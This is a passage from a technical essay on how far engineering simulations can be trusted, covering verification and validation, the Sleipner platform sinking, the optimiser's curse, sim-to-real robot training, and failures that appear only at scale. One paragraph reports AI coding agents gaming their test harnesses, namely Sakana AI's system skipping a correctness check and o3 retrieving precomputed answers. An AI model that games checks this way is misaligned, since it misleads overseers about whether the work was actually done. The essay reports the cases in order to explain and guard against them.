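In the 2022 edition, however, programmes that tested their critical manufacturing processes on a pilot production line had larger schedule growth than those that did not, and GAO could not explain why. Perhaps programmes build pilot lines when they expect manufacturing to be difficult. If so, the pilot lines did not cause the delays. Similarly, programmes that used prototypes may have had smaller overruns partly because their projects were easier. Prototypes probably save some time, because engineers can fix a defect before production hardware depends on it, but 27 programmes are too few to separate that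 saving from the effect of an easier project.

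## How far a simulation can be trusted

Engineers can't always build a prototype and test it to destruction. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, is not allowed to run some tests, and others cost too much, cause pollution or use up scarce units. *V&V/UQ Activities to Help Support Computational Simulation Credibility* (Witkowski, 2016) describes the checks Sandia applies to the simulations it relies on instead.

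Three kinds of checks help show how far a simulation can be trusted. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, both in general and in the particular run. Validation checks whether the equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how errors in the inputs, the numerical method and the equations affect the prediction.

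### Checking the program

Most engineering simulations divide an object into a mesh of small pieces, called elements. The program then solves an approximate version of the equations on that mesh. In code verification, engineers run the program on a problem whose exact answer they already know.

Few realistic problems have a known answer, so engineers often manufacture one. They choose a solution, put it into the equation the program solves and work out what load would produce it. They then give the program that load and check whether it returns the solution they chose.

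The equation −u″ = f gives the sag u of a stretched string under a load f. Suppose an engineer chooses u = sin(πx) for a string running from x = 0 to x = 1. Differentiating twice gives the load, f = π² sin(πx). A standard method that divides the string into 4, 8 and then 16 equal parts overestimates the sag by 5.3%, 1.3% and 0.32%. The error falls by a factor of about four each time the spacing halves, as theory predicts for this method.

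If the error shrinks more slowly than expected as the spacing is reduced, there is usually a mistake in the code, even if the answers look plausible. Witkowski shows two versions of a program that calculates temperatures. The error shrank with the square of the spacing in one version, but only in proportion to the spacing in the other.

Passing such tests doesn't mean the program can be trusted for every use. A Sandia tool compares the features an analyst's simulation uses with those the test problems cover. In one example, the tests covered 68% of the features but only 36% of the interactions between them.

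### Refining the mesh

A correct program can still give a wrong answer on a coarse mesh. In solution verification, engineers repeat the run on finer meshes and use the changes in the answer to estimate the remaining error.

Suppose an engineer calculates the force in a wall on three meshes, halving the spacing each time, and gets 84, 96 and 99. The first change is 12 and the second is 3, a quarter as large. If the pattern continues, the next changes will be 3/4, 3/16 and so on, which add up to 1:

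99 + (99 − 96) / (4 − 1) = 100

The estimated true value is therefore 100. The result from the finest mesh was about 1% too low and the result from the coarsest was 16% too low, but an engineer with only the coarsest result could not have known that.

Extrapolating like this works only once the results have settled into a regular pattern. In NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a worked exercise from an engineering simulation association, one estimate of the bending in a wall got worse when the number of elements along each edge rose from two to four, and it took 32 to get within 5%. At a perfectly sharp corner the equations give an infinite stress, so refining the mesh there never produces a final value.

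### Comparing with experiments

Validation requires measurements from the real world. Many models also need measurements for calibration, in which engineers adjust unknown quantities, such as the friction in a joint, until the model's results match the measurements. Data used for calibration can't serve as an independent test, because engineers have already fitted the model to it. Engineers need to set aside the results of some experiments and predict them without adjusting the model further.

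Shaw, Luckring and colleagues say in *Exploitation of a Validation Hierarchy for Modeling and Simulation* that a validation experiment also has to record everything the simulation needs as input, such as the starting temperature and the way the rig holds the specimen. Otherwise the analyst can explain away a mismatch by guessing a different value for an input that nobody measured.

Witkowski advises setting the required accuracy before comparing a simulation with measurements, and warns against judging the match by looking at two lines on a graph. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) requires the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the measurements to overlap at least partly. Overlap alone is a weak test because a very vague prediction overlaps with almost anything, but NASA also requires projects to define what counts as a good match.

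### Outside the tested range

Each successful comparison validates one output of the model under one set of conditions. NASA calls the region enclosing these comparisons the domain of validation, and the region where the real system operates or will operate the domain of operation. A prediction outside the domain of validation is an extrapolation, and nobody has measured the model's error there.

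A simple model of a spring makes the force proportional to the stretch. It may match every measurement up to 10 centimetres and be badly wrong at 30, where the metal has permanently deformed. Engineers who ran more tests below 10 centimetres would become more confident in the model but learn nothing about its accuracy at 30.

Shaw and colleagues point out that extrapolating can be reasonable where a system's response is nearly linear. Engineers need a separate reason, usually from physics, to expect the response to stay that way. Predictions within the tested range can also fail if behaviour changes suddenly between two test points. Testing each input across its own range still leaves most combinations untried, since ten inputs, each set either high or low, give 1,024 combinations.

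### Variability and ignorance

Some uncertainty comes from real variation. Batches of concrete, for example, differ in strength, and more testing can measure the differences but not remove them. Other uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more knowledge would reduce it. An engineer may not know the average strength of a new mix, or whether the strength formula applies to an unusual joint.

Analysts deal with variation by drawing many sets of inputs from their known distributions, running the simulation on each and looking at the spread of results. Ignorance about an input's value is harder to represent, because nobody has a distribution to draw from.

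Suppose the strength of a wall varies with a standard deviation of 10, the load is 70, and engineers know only that the average strength is between 90 and 110. If strengths follow a bell curve, the chance that the wall is too weak is 2.3% with an average of 90 and 0.003% with an average of 110. Treating every average in that range as equally likely gives a single figure of about 0.4%. That figure depends on an assumption for which the engineers have no evidence, even though it looks more precise than the range. Reporting the whole range shows that they need more tests.

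Errors in a simulation's equations also reflect a lack of knowledge. Shaw and colleagues write that analysts commonly underestimate these errors, especially for structures built from many parts, where the connections between them contribute much of the uncertainty.

### Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. Its concrete base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards to support the deck. On 23 August 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord when they heard a loud bang and water rushed in. The base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but losses totalled about $700 million.

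*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) traced the Sleipner platform's failure to the wall of a "tricell", a small, seawater-filled triangular gap between the main cells. The designers had divided the base into 23,000 elements to calculate the forces. Shear forces push neighbouring parts of a wall in opposite directions. Statoil, the platform's operator, found that the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were only 53% of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991).

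Routine code verification would probably have missed this error. NAFEMS got an error of similar size from a coarse mesh of distorted elements like the one the designers had used. The same kind of element gave accurate average forces when it was rectangular, so a standard test with rectangular elements would not have revealed the error.

Solution verification would have exposed the error in the computed force. The answer would have changed substantially on a finer mesh around the tricell, and the designers could then have kept refining the mesh or modelled that area separately. A hand calculation would have been quicker still, because the shear force at each end of the wall must be half the total force of the water on it.

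But correcting the force would not have made the wall safe, because the designers had also overestimated its strength. Collins and colleagues, who express water pressure as a depth, report that the wall had to resist 70 metres safely, so with the intended safety margin it should not have failed below 105. The design formula, from the Norwegian concrete code, gave a failure depth of 120 metres, but the real wall failed at about 65. Statoil also concluded that correct forces would not have been enough for a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

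The designers could have caught the second error through validation, by loading a full-size piece of the joint until it broke. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, commissioned such tests only after the sinking. Its full-scale trial of eight test sections confirmed the engineers' explanation, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

Repeating the simulation with different concrete strengths or water levels would not have helped much, because every run would have used the same mesh and formula. Uncertainty quantification would have needed to allow for errors in the formula, which someone would first have had to suspect.

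Collins and Vecchio later analysed the wall with a program developed at their university, and their first run put failure at 62 metres. The match is impressive, but an analysis run after the accident is weaker evidence than a forecast. Engineers designed the replacement largely by hand and had built most of it before the new computer results arrived. They joined it to its deck in April 1993.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

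NASA developed its simulation standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Project teams grade a model on five factors, including its data, verification and validation, and grade each set of results on six more, including the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty and how well the proposed use matches what people have used the model for before. Each factor gets a level from 0 to 4. For two of them, the levels are roughly as follows:

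| Level | Validation | Match with earlier uses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs agree with the real system in its operating environment, across the full range of operation | Within the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | All important outputs agree with the real system in a representative environment, across much of the range | Within the range covered by verification, with minor differences |
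| 2 | Some important outputs agree with a similar system | Within the model's limits, with moderate differences |
| 1 | The equations and assumptions suit the problem | The right kind of model, but a first use or a very different one |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

NASA advises against combining the factors into one score, because good management records can't compensate for missing experiments. The scale permits extrapolation, but a result from outside the domain of validation can score no higher than 3 for its match with earlier uses.

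How strictly a project should follow the standard depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation and how bad a wrong decision would be. For Sleipner, the simulation was a main source of evidence and an error could destroy the structure. NASA considers full compliance clearly appropriate in such cases.

Under ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the developer states the question and defines the simulation's role in answering it. The developer then rates the risk of relying on the simulation, based on how much it influences the decision and how much harm could result if it is wrong. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence that the simulation can be trusted.

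If a company uses a simulation to choose which of ten heart valve designs to test on the bench, a mistake wastes some tests. If the simulation replaces the bench tests, a mistake could reach patients, so the same model needs much better validation. A company that cannot validate the model that well can give the simulation a smaller role. NIBIB, a US biomedical research institute, published slides on the standard that describe this option.

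The method is less helpful where controlled experiments are hard to arrange. According to slides from the FDA, the US medical regulator, V&V 40 implicitly assumes bench tests planned in advance. The agency's guidance extends the method beyond such tests.

### Digital twins and the T-7A

A digital twin takes in data from one particular machine, so operators can use it to estimate that machine's wear and decide when to inspect it. The twin's predictions may improve as data arrive, at least for conditions like those the machine has already operated in.

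The updates also make checking harder, since each one can change a model engineers have already validated. The US National Academies, in *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), concluded that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification must continue throughout a twin's life, and that existing methods were not designed for this. They also found a lack of standards for reporting these checks when models rely on machine learning.

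The T-7A Red Hawk, a US Air Force training jet, shows that a lot of testing can remain after a fast digital design. Boeing and its partner Saab used digital methods to design and build the first two aircraft quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Test T-7 Aircraft Could Help Air Force Make Up for Data* reports that this speed made Boeing confident in a compressed schedule that would have the jet ready for initial service by the end of 2024.

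Ground and flight tests then revealed a series of problems. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported early on that the escape system and the canopy's resistance to bird strikes did not meet minimum safety requirements. In February 2024, tests in a climate chamber revealed several problems that required a second round of testing. DOT&E reported that year that the government had yet to complete most of its planned test points.

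In fiscal 2025, Boeing's tests focused on the escape system, flight control software, propulsion, vibration and stability at high angles of attack, when the nose points well above the direction of travel. Aviation Week reports that data from Boeing's prototypes could not count as formal test data because the later aircraft differed substantially from them. On NASA's scale, measurements from a similar aircraft would support validation only to level 2.

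The programme has since moved forward with some problems unresolved. Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk cleared for low-rate initial production* (2026) announced the start of limited production in May. In June, Daleo's *Next-Gen Air Force Trainers Have 'Serious' Flight Concerns* (2026) reported that the jet still could not fly in rain. Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk* (2026) describes an internal Air Force presentation that assigned the first aircraft a "serious" airworthiness risk for several years. The aircraft received that rating because Boeing had failed to obtain data from suppliers, not because of a new discovery in flight.

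The T-7A's escape system had its final sled test in the autumn, with an ejection at a simulated 550 knots (Comoglio, 2026, *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test*). Seck (2026) wrote in *Too easy to fly?* in November that the jet could formally enter service as soon as 2027.

Aircraft designed by older methods also need changes after testing, so these problems don't show that digital design made the T-7A worse. But the speed of the design work was a poor guide to how long testing would take.

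### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can establish that a model of a natural system is true. Such systems are open to water, heat and other outside influences, and scientists never know all the relevant conditions. Several different models may fit the same observations, and two errors may cancel out, so agreement with data supports a model but does not prove it.

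Sleipner's designers underestimated the force on the wall and overestimated its strength, and both mistakes made the wall look safer. If they had overestimated the force instead, the two errors could have offset each other, and a load test might have agreed with a model that was wrong in two ways.

Engineers reply that they use "validation" in a weaker sense. For Shaw and colleagues, validation measures how accurately a model represents the world for a particular use, and does not establish that the model is true. ASME's teaching guide *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) opens with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful.

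Engineers can check a simulation of a valve or an aircraft wing against repeated tests in conditions close to those of use. Checks against past data give less reason to trust a simulation of groundwater around a waste store over thousands of years, or of a species spreading through an ecosystem. The model may match decades of records, but the prediction that matters is far outside the range those records cover.

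### Credibility and reliability

Szabó objects instead that meeting standards such as NASA's shows that a team followed a good process, when the decision-maker needs to know how large the error is. A team could comply fully and still be unable to say whether a spacecraft's safety margins are accurate to within 3%. Szabó writes for ESRD, a simulation software firm that could gain if customers demanded stricter control of numerical errors. But the argument is supported by Sleipner, where Collins and colleagues note that expensive and very formal quality assurance did not detect the design errors.

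NASA's higher levels include some of what Szabó wants. Level 3 for verification requires all important model errors to meet limits set by the project, and level 3 for uncertainty requires a numerical estimate that combines all known sources of uncertainty. A decision-maker can also see from a low grade that this evidence is missing. But a project can report a low grade and still comply, and the known sources of uncertainty at Sleipner would not have included the faulty strength formula.

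Szabó's rule is to trust predictions only inside the "domain of calibration", the range supported by a model's assumptions and experimental data. The rule is sound but hard to apply to one of Szabó's own examples, in which an officer has to decide whether a helicopter damaged in a war zone can fly 250 miles to a repair facility. Szabó says the officer needs the probability of catastrophic failure. Unless engineers have already tested similar damage, that probability would be an extrapolation, and the officer would need to know that too.

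## When an optimiser exploits errors in the simulator

Engineers often use a simulator to check a single existing design. They can also use it to search, by having a program generate thousands of designs, simulate each one and keep the one with the highest score. Searching requires a much more reliable simulator. A simulator that is accurate for almost every design can still lead to a bad choice, because any design it badly overrates is likely to get the highest score.

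Suppose a simulator scores 999 of every 1,000 designs correctly, but a bug greatly inflates the score of the other one. An engineer who simulates a single design has a 0.1% chance of being misled. An optimiser that tries 5,000 designs has a 99.3% chance of hitting the bug at least once, and it will then pick a design whose score is wrong. Validation would probably miss the bug, because engineers can compare the simulator with measurements of only a few designs.

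### The optimiser's curse

Searching for the design with the best simulated result also causes trouble when the simulator has no bugs, only random errors that average out to zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winning design scores at least as high as the truly best design, and its true value is no higher. The winner's score must therefore exceed its true value by at least as much as the best design's score exceeds that design's true value. This excess averages zero for the best design, so the average for the winner can't be negative, and in practice it is usually positive.

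The size of the excess depends on how many designs compete. Suppose all of them are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single score has a 0.13% chance of being more than 3 points too high. Among 1,000 scores, the chance that at least one is that far too high is 74%.

Real designs differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. If quality also follows a bell curve, the genuine share is, on average:

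variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

When quality varies as much as the error does, this comes to one half. The table gives the averages for both cases, in standard deviations of the error:

| Designs tried | Winner's apparent lead if all are equally good | Winner's apparent lead if quality varies as much as error | Genuine part of that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
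| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

A wider search therefore still finds better designs, although the simulator also overrates the winner by more. This result depends on the bell curve. If the simulator has a rare, enormous error like the bug above, a wider search mostly finds designs that exploit it, and the winner may be no better than a design picked at random.

The optimiser's curse weakens when the options' true values are far apart. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the best option scores highest 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave this average as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributes to an error in the simulation used to calculate it.

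An error in the simulator distorts the choice of design only if it favours some designs over others. If the simulator uses the wrong air density and this takes five points off every aircraft, the best aircraft still wins, though its score is wrong.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and move it towards what the engineer expected before seeing it. This can change the ranking if some scores are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19, and the highest label is 60. Anyone who knows how noisy those nine labels are should take the box marked 50. But Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities this method needs would come from. For a new type of design,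 engineers may not know how much quality varies or how large the simulator's errors are.

### Deciding when to stop training

Robot engineers can train a policy, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands, by running it in a simulator and repeatedly adjusting it to raise its score. These adjustments can exploit errors in the simulator, which raises the score without making the real robot perform better. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) gives a method for estimating how much this inflates the score and deciding when to stop training.

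Nobody knows the exact friction, masses and delays of a real robot, so they treat each plausible set of values as a separate version of the simulator. Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over all versions, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over n versions drawn at random. Training can use only the second. The simulation optimisation bias is the amount by which the best score in the sample exceeds, on average, the best score that any policy could achieve over all versions:

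bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

The optimality gap describes one trained policy, θc, and is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy:

gap(θc) = max J(θ) − J(θc)

In one worked example, a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus must set the spring to keep the flight as low as possible without knowing which planet it is. With 30 random draws of the planet, the best setting for those draws appeared about 0.9 metres better than any setting could achieve on average. The setting the optimiser actually chose was about 4.2 metres worse than the best possible on average. The 30 draws gave an estimate of 5.0 metres, which cautiously overstated the gap.

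To estimate the gap for a robot, the software trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators. It then draws several new sets and, starting from the candidate, trains a reference policy on each. It compares each reference with the candidate on the simulators used to train that reference. This gives the reference an advantage, so the difference tends to overstate the candidate's gap. The software calculates an upper confidence bound on the gap from many such differences. If the bound is below the engineers' threshold, training stops. Otherwise the software trains a new candidate on more simulators.

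Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two real machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the real machines in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Policies trained on many versions of the simulator succeeded in most cases.

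The bound applies only if the real robot resembles one of the simulated versions, which nobody can guarantee. It doesn't account for effects that every version leaves out. Muratore and colleagues suspected such an effect in the cart, whose plastic gear was badly worn.

### Bugs, loopholes and software tests

Some optimisers find outright mistakes in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from programs that imitate evolution. One program was designing a system to brake landing aircraft and earned a better score for putting less force on them. It found solutions with forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero. In another case, simulated creatures were supposed to evolve ways of moving quickly, and some grew very tall and fell over. The physics was correct, but the score rewarded speed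 without requiring the creatures to walk. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) mentions a game in which simulated agents gained an advantage by exploiting the physics engine, the software that calculates how objects move and collide.

AI agents that write software can exploit a test harness, the program that runs and scores their code. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote very fast code for graphics chips. The company then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the harness that let some of the code skip the correctness check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that instead of doing the task, OpenAI's model o3 had sometimes retrieved the answer that the harness had already calculated.

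A test harness is a kind of simulator too, since it stands in for the people who will use the code. An agent that makes hundreds of attempts has more chances to find a loophole, and engineers can't tell from its score whether it has found one. They can keep the tests and answers out of the agent's reach, but they also need to read the highest-scoring code or run it on problems the agent has not seen.

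### Where robot simulators go wrong

The reality gap is the difference between a design's performance in simulation and its performance in the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls this the performance gap, and uses "reality gap" for the differences between the simulated and real environments. The distinction is useful because a robust policy can perform well in the world even if its simulator was inaccurate.

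Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, divides the causes into four:

| Cause | Example | How engineers can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Real joints flex, and motors weaken as the battery voltage drops | Send the same commands to the simulated and real robots and compare their movements |
| Observation | A depth camera fails on shiny surfaces | Compare sensor readings in matching situations |
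| Distribution | The robot meets objects or rooms that training did not cover | Compare failure rates across conditions |
| Objective | The simulator counts a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, but it would not stay in place | Check simulated successes against physical results |

More accurate physics would not fix the last cause, because the simulator would still be rewarding the wrong outcome.

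A simulator's accuracy also matters more for some behaviours than others. In *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) point out that people usually build simulators to predict accurately but train policies to score well, and the most accurate simulator need not produce the best policy. They adjust the simulator according to how well the policies trained in it perform in the real world, though so far they have demonstrated this only on simple examples with a simulated "real world". But Aljalbout and colleagues cite a related result in which models fitted closely around high-scoring behaviour led to better control than models fitted equally well everywhere.

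### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary simulator properties such as masses, friction, delays and lighting during training. A policy then gains little by exploiting one friction value. The idea goes back at least to 1995, when researchers added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors. In 2019 OpenAI used an automated version to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The hand solved cubes needing 15 turns in six of ten trials, and the hardest cubes in two of ten.

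The engineers have to choose sensible ranges. If a range barely includes the true value, training will rarely cover that value, and if the ranges are too wide, the policy becomes overcautious. As with the Sleipner simulation, varying the inputs can't correct the model itself. To take an example from *Physical AI*, no choice of parameters will repair a simulator that leaves out twisting cables.

Engineers can also use an ensemble, a set of different models, and train mainly on the ones in which a policy does worst. In experiments by Muratore, Gienger and Peters, a method of this kind performed better in difficult conditions, such as low friction, but somewhat worse in normal ones. An ensemble does not protect against errors that all its models share. If every model treats the robot's joints as rigid, a policy that depends on rigid joints will perform better in all of them than on the real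 robot.

Engineers can also penalise designs that fall outside the range in which they have validated the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method that compares simulated movements with real data and penalises actions for which the two disagree. A simpler option is to limit a robot's speed, since slow movements are less sensitive to errors in the model. These restrictions may exclude the best designs along with the overrated ones.

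Testing a policy in a second simulator that wasn't used in training can reveal that the policy depends on a quirk of the first. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues report notable differences when researchers moved a policy between two physics engines. But two engines may share the same simplifications, and the second simulator stops being an independent check if engineers keep using it to choose between policies. If they take the ten best policies and pick the one that scores highest in the second simulator, the optimiser's curse applies to its errors as well.

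Of these checks, only real trials can reveal an effect missing from every simulator. *Physical AI* illustrates this with an imagined fleet of robots that open kitchen drawers. At one site the robots keep getting stuck, although the drawer opens easily in a simulation rebuilt from their records. Pulling the real drawer with a force sensor reveals a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulation lacked. The engineers add both to the simulation, retrain the policy and test it on drawers they did not use to make the repair.

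Since real trials are expensive, researchers combine them with simulated ones. A method called SureSim runs a small number of matched trials in both settings, estimates the simulator's error, and uses that estimate to correct the results of many more simulated trials. It needed 20–25% fewer real trials to estimate real performance with the same precision. This reduction is modest, and engineers have to recheck the correction whenever the policy or the conditions change.

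Other researchers ask only whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. WorldGym tests policies inside a learned video model. On one set of tabletop tasks, its success rates correlated with real ones at 0.78. A simulator could achieve that correlation while overestimating every policy's success rate, so the result is better evidence that WorldGym can compare policies than that it can predict how often one will succeed.

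### How well transfer works now

Simulation has nevertheless become one of the most successful ways to train robots. According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real legged robots without further training. Their training relies on randomised simulators and on motor models learned from real data. Aljalbout and colleagues also report that drones using policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions in races.

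Handling objects is harder, because the result depends on contact, materials that deform and what the cameras see. Training for these tasks usually includes some real data. But in the InternData-A1 study, a model first trained only on 630,000 simulated robot movements matched one first trained largely on real data. On four tasks, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples worked as well as 200 real ones. Simulated data work best where success depends mostly on shape and position, such as picking up an object and putting it down.

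Researchers call a transfer "zero-shot" if the policy had no further training on the real robot. They may still have used real measurements to set the simulator's parameters, rebuild a scene or choose which version of the policy to keep. *Physical AI* recommends reporting all of these uses, since otherwise nobody can tell how much of the success came from the simulation.

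## Failures seen only in flight, at full size or under full load

If a simulator leaves out a drawer's damper, the omission shows up the first time the robot pulls a real drawer. Other failures don't appear even in a physical trial, because the trial is too small, too lightly loaded or done only on the ground.

### Size: the T2 Laboratories explosion

By the square-cube rule, a vessel made ten times as long, wide and high has a hundred times the surface area and a thousand times the volume. A chemical reaction gives off heat throughout the volume, but the heat escapes through the surface, so the larger vessel can remove only a tenth as much heat per litre.

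The temperature holds steady when the heat produced equals the heat removed:

q × V = U × A × ΔT

Here q is the heat each litre produces, V the volume, A the wall area, U the heat that passes through each unit of wall area per degree, and ΔT the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant. The difference needed is therefore proportional to V/A, which grows in proportion to the vessel's length. If a flask loses heat as fast as it produces it when its contents are 5°C warmer than the coolant, a vessel ten times as large in every dimension needs a difference of 50°C. But many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C, while heat loss rises only in proportion to ΔT. Beyond some temperature the mixture produces heat faster than the walls can remove it, and the reaction runs away.

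T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive called MCMT until an explosion destroyed its plant. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the owners, a chemist, first ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, which sometimes needed heating but never cooling. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. If it had been the same shape as the glass one, it would have had about one twenty-first as much wall area per litre.

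The first production batch, in January 2004, became unexpectedly hot, and T2 added cooling to the step where this happened. The reaction ran out of control in the fifth batch, and the tenth batch overheated. T2 changed the recipe each time instead of repeating a batch to find the cause, and after batch 11 it told investors that full-scale production had succeeded. In 2005 it made the batches a third larger, and CSB found no record of any new analysis.

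On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst, and its contents exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. Four people died and 32 were injured.

The investigators found that the sodium and the solvent began a second, much more violent reaction above 390°F (199°C). The chemist had reported that the test batches never went above 380°F (193°C), just below that threshold.

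CSB produced the second reaction in a small sealed test cell, so finding it did not require a large reactor. The test instrument kept the sample from losing much heat, which reproduced the poor heat loss that makes a large reactor dangerous. A review might also have helped. One of T2's consultants had recommended a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what would happen if each step went wrong, but investigators found no evidence that T2 did one.

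The 174 earlier batches tested normal operation at full scale but gave little evidence about a serious loss of cooling, which nobody had tried on purpose. Companies still get reaction hazards wrong. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) lists understanding of these hazards among the safety issues in a 2024 accident in Louisville, Kentucky.

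### Thresholds: the Millennium Bridge

At T2, the risk grew steadily with size. Some designs behave well up to a certain load and then change abruptly.

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. The deck swayed sideways so much that people clung to the balustrades, and the bridge closed two days later. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, written by two engineers from Arup, which designed the bridge, reports that the vertical movement was within the limits predicted in the design.

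Arup had people walk on moving platforms in laboratories and sent crowds across the closed bridge. The average sideways force from each walker turned out to be proportional to the sideways speed of the deck:

F = K × V

Because this force pushes the way the deck is already moving, it adds energy to the sway. The bridge's natural damping removes energy, also in proportion to speed. If the damping is c, then N walkers reduce it to roughly c − N × K, which reaches zero at a critical number of walkers:

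N = c / K

With fewer people than this, any sway dies away. With more, it grows until people can no longer walk normally.

In December 2000, engineers added walkers to the north span in steps. The sway began abruptly at about 165 people, a figure cited in *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh, 2016). According to the formula, 150 walkers would have left about 9% of the damping. The bridge would therefore have passed a test with 150 people, even one repeated daily for a year, although 170 could set it swaying.

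Arup proposed that walkers fall into step with a slight sway and so increase it. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) turned this into a mathematical model in which the sway and the walking in step emerge together at a critical crowd size. The Royal Society's *Scientist solves first day wobbles for Millennium Bridge* (2008) reports that John Macdonald of the University of Bristol challenged the explanation that year.

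Belykh, Bocian, Macdonald and colleagues later argued in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021) that walking in step is a result of the sway, not its cause. If two people's steps mirror each other on a still deck, their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck moves left while each has a foot planted, one person's leg leans further over and the other's becomes more upright. The pushes no longer cancel, and the difference acts in the direction the deck is moving. A crowd can therefore increase the sway without walking in step.

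The observations support this account. Almost 30 bridges have swayed under crowds, and there is little evidence that people walked in step on them. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol swayed at two frequencies at once, neither of which matched the average walking pace. Allan McRobie, an engineer at Cambridge, was an author of both the 2005 model and the 2021 paper that rejects its explanation.

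Engineers could repair the bridge before anyone settled the argument, because extra damping raises the critical number of pedestrians under either theory. Arup added fluid dampers, and AISC (2002), the American steel construction institute, describes tests with groups of up to 2,000 people. The cause matters more for other bridges, because if the sway depended on people matching their pace to the deck, engineers might decide that a bridge with a very low natural frequency was safe. Arup's crowd tests found no lower limit on the frequencies at which a bridge can sway this way.

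Crowds had already made other bridges sway, including a large road bridge in Auckland in 1975, but few bridge engineers knew about it. As with the chip on the WIRE telescope, a reviewer who happened to know of the earlier cases could have raised the problem from the design on paper.

### Load: software that stays overloaded

The Millennium Bridge stopped swaying when people left it or stood still, but some computer systems stay overloaded after the original cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues named these failures and gave them a common explanation in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021).

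Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Users' programs give up on a slow answer and try again, up to three times. A short burst of traffic slows the service so much that every request times out and is sent four times. When the burst ends, the normal 800 requests a second have become 3,200, so the service is still overloaded, and it spends its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. It recovers only if the original demand falls below 250 a second, because four times 250 is 1,000.

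Below 250, this service is stable and recovers without help. Between 250 and 1,000 it is vulnerable, meaning it works normally until something overloads it. Once the overload sustains itself, the service is in a metastable failure.

Companies accept the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

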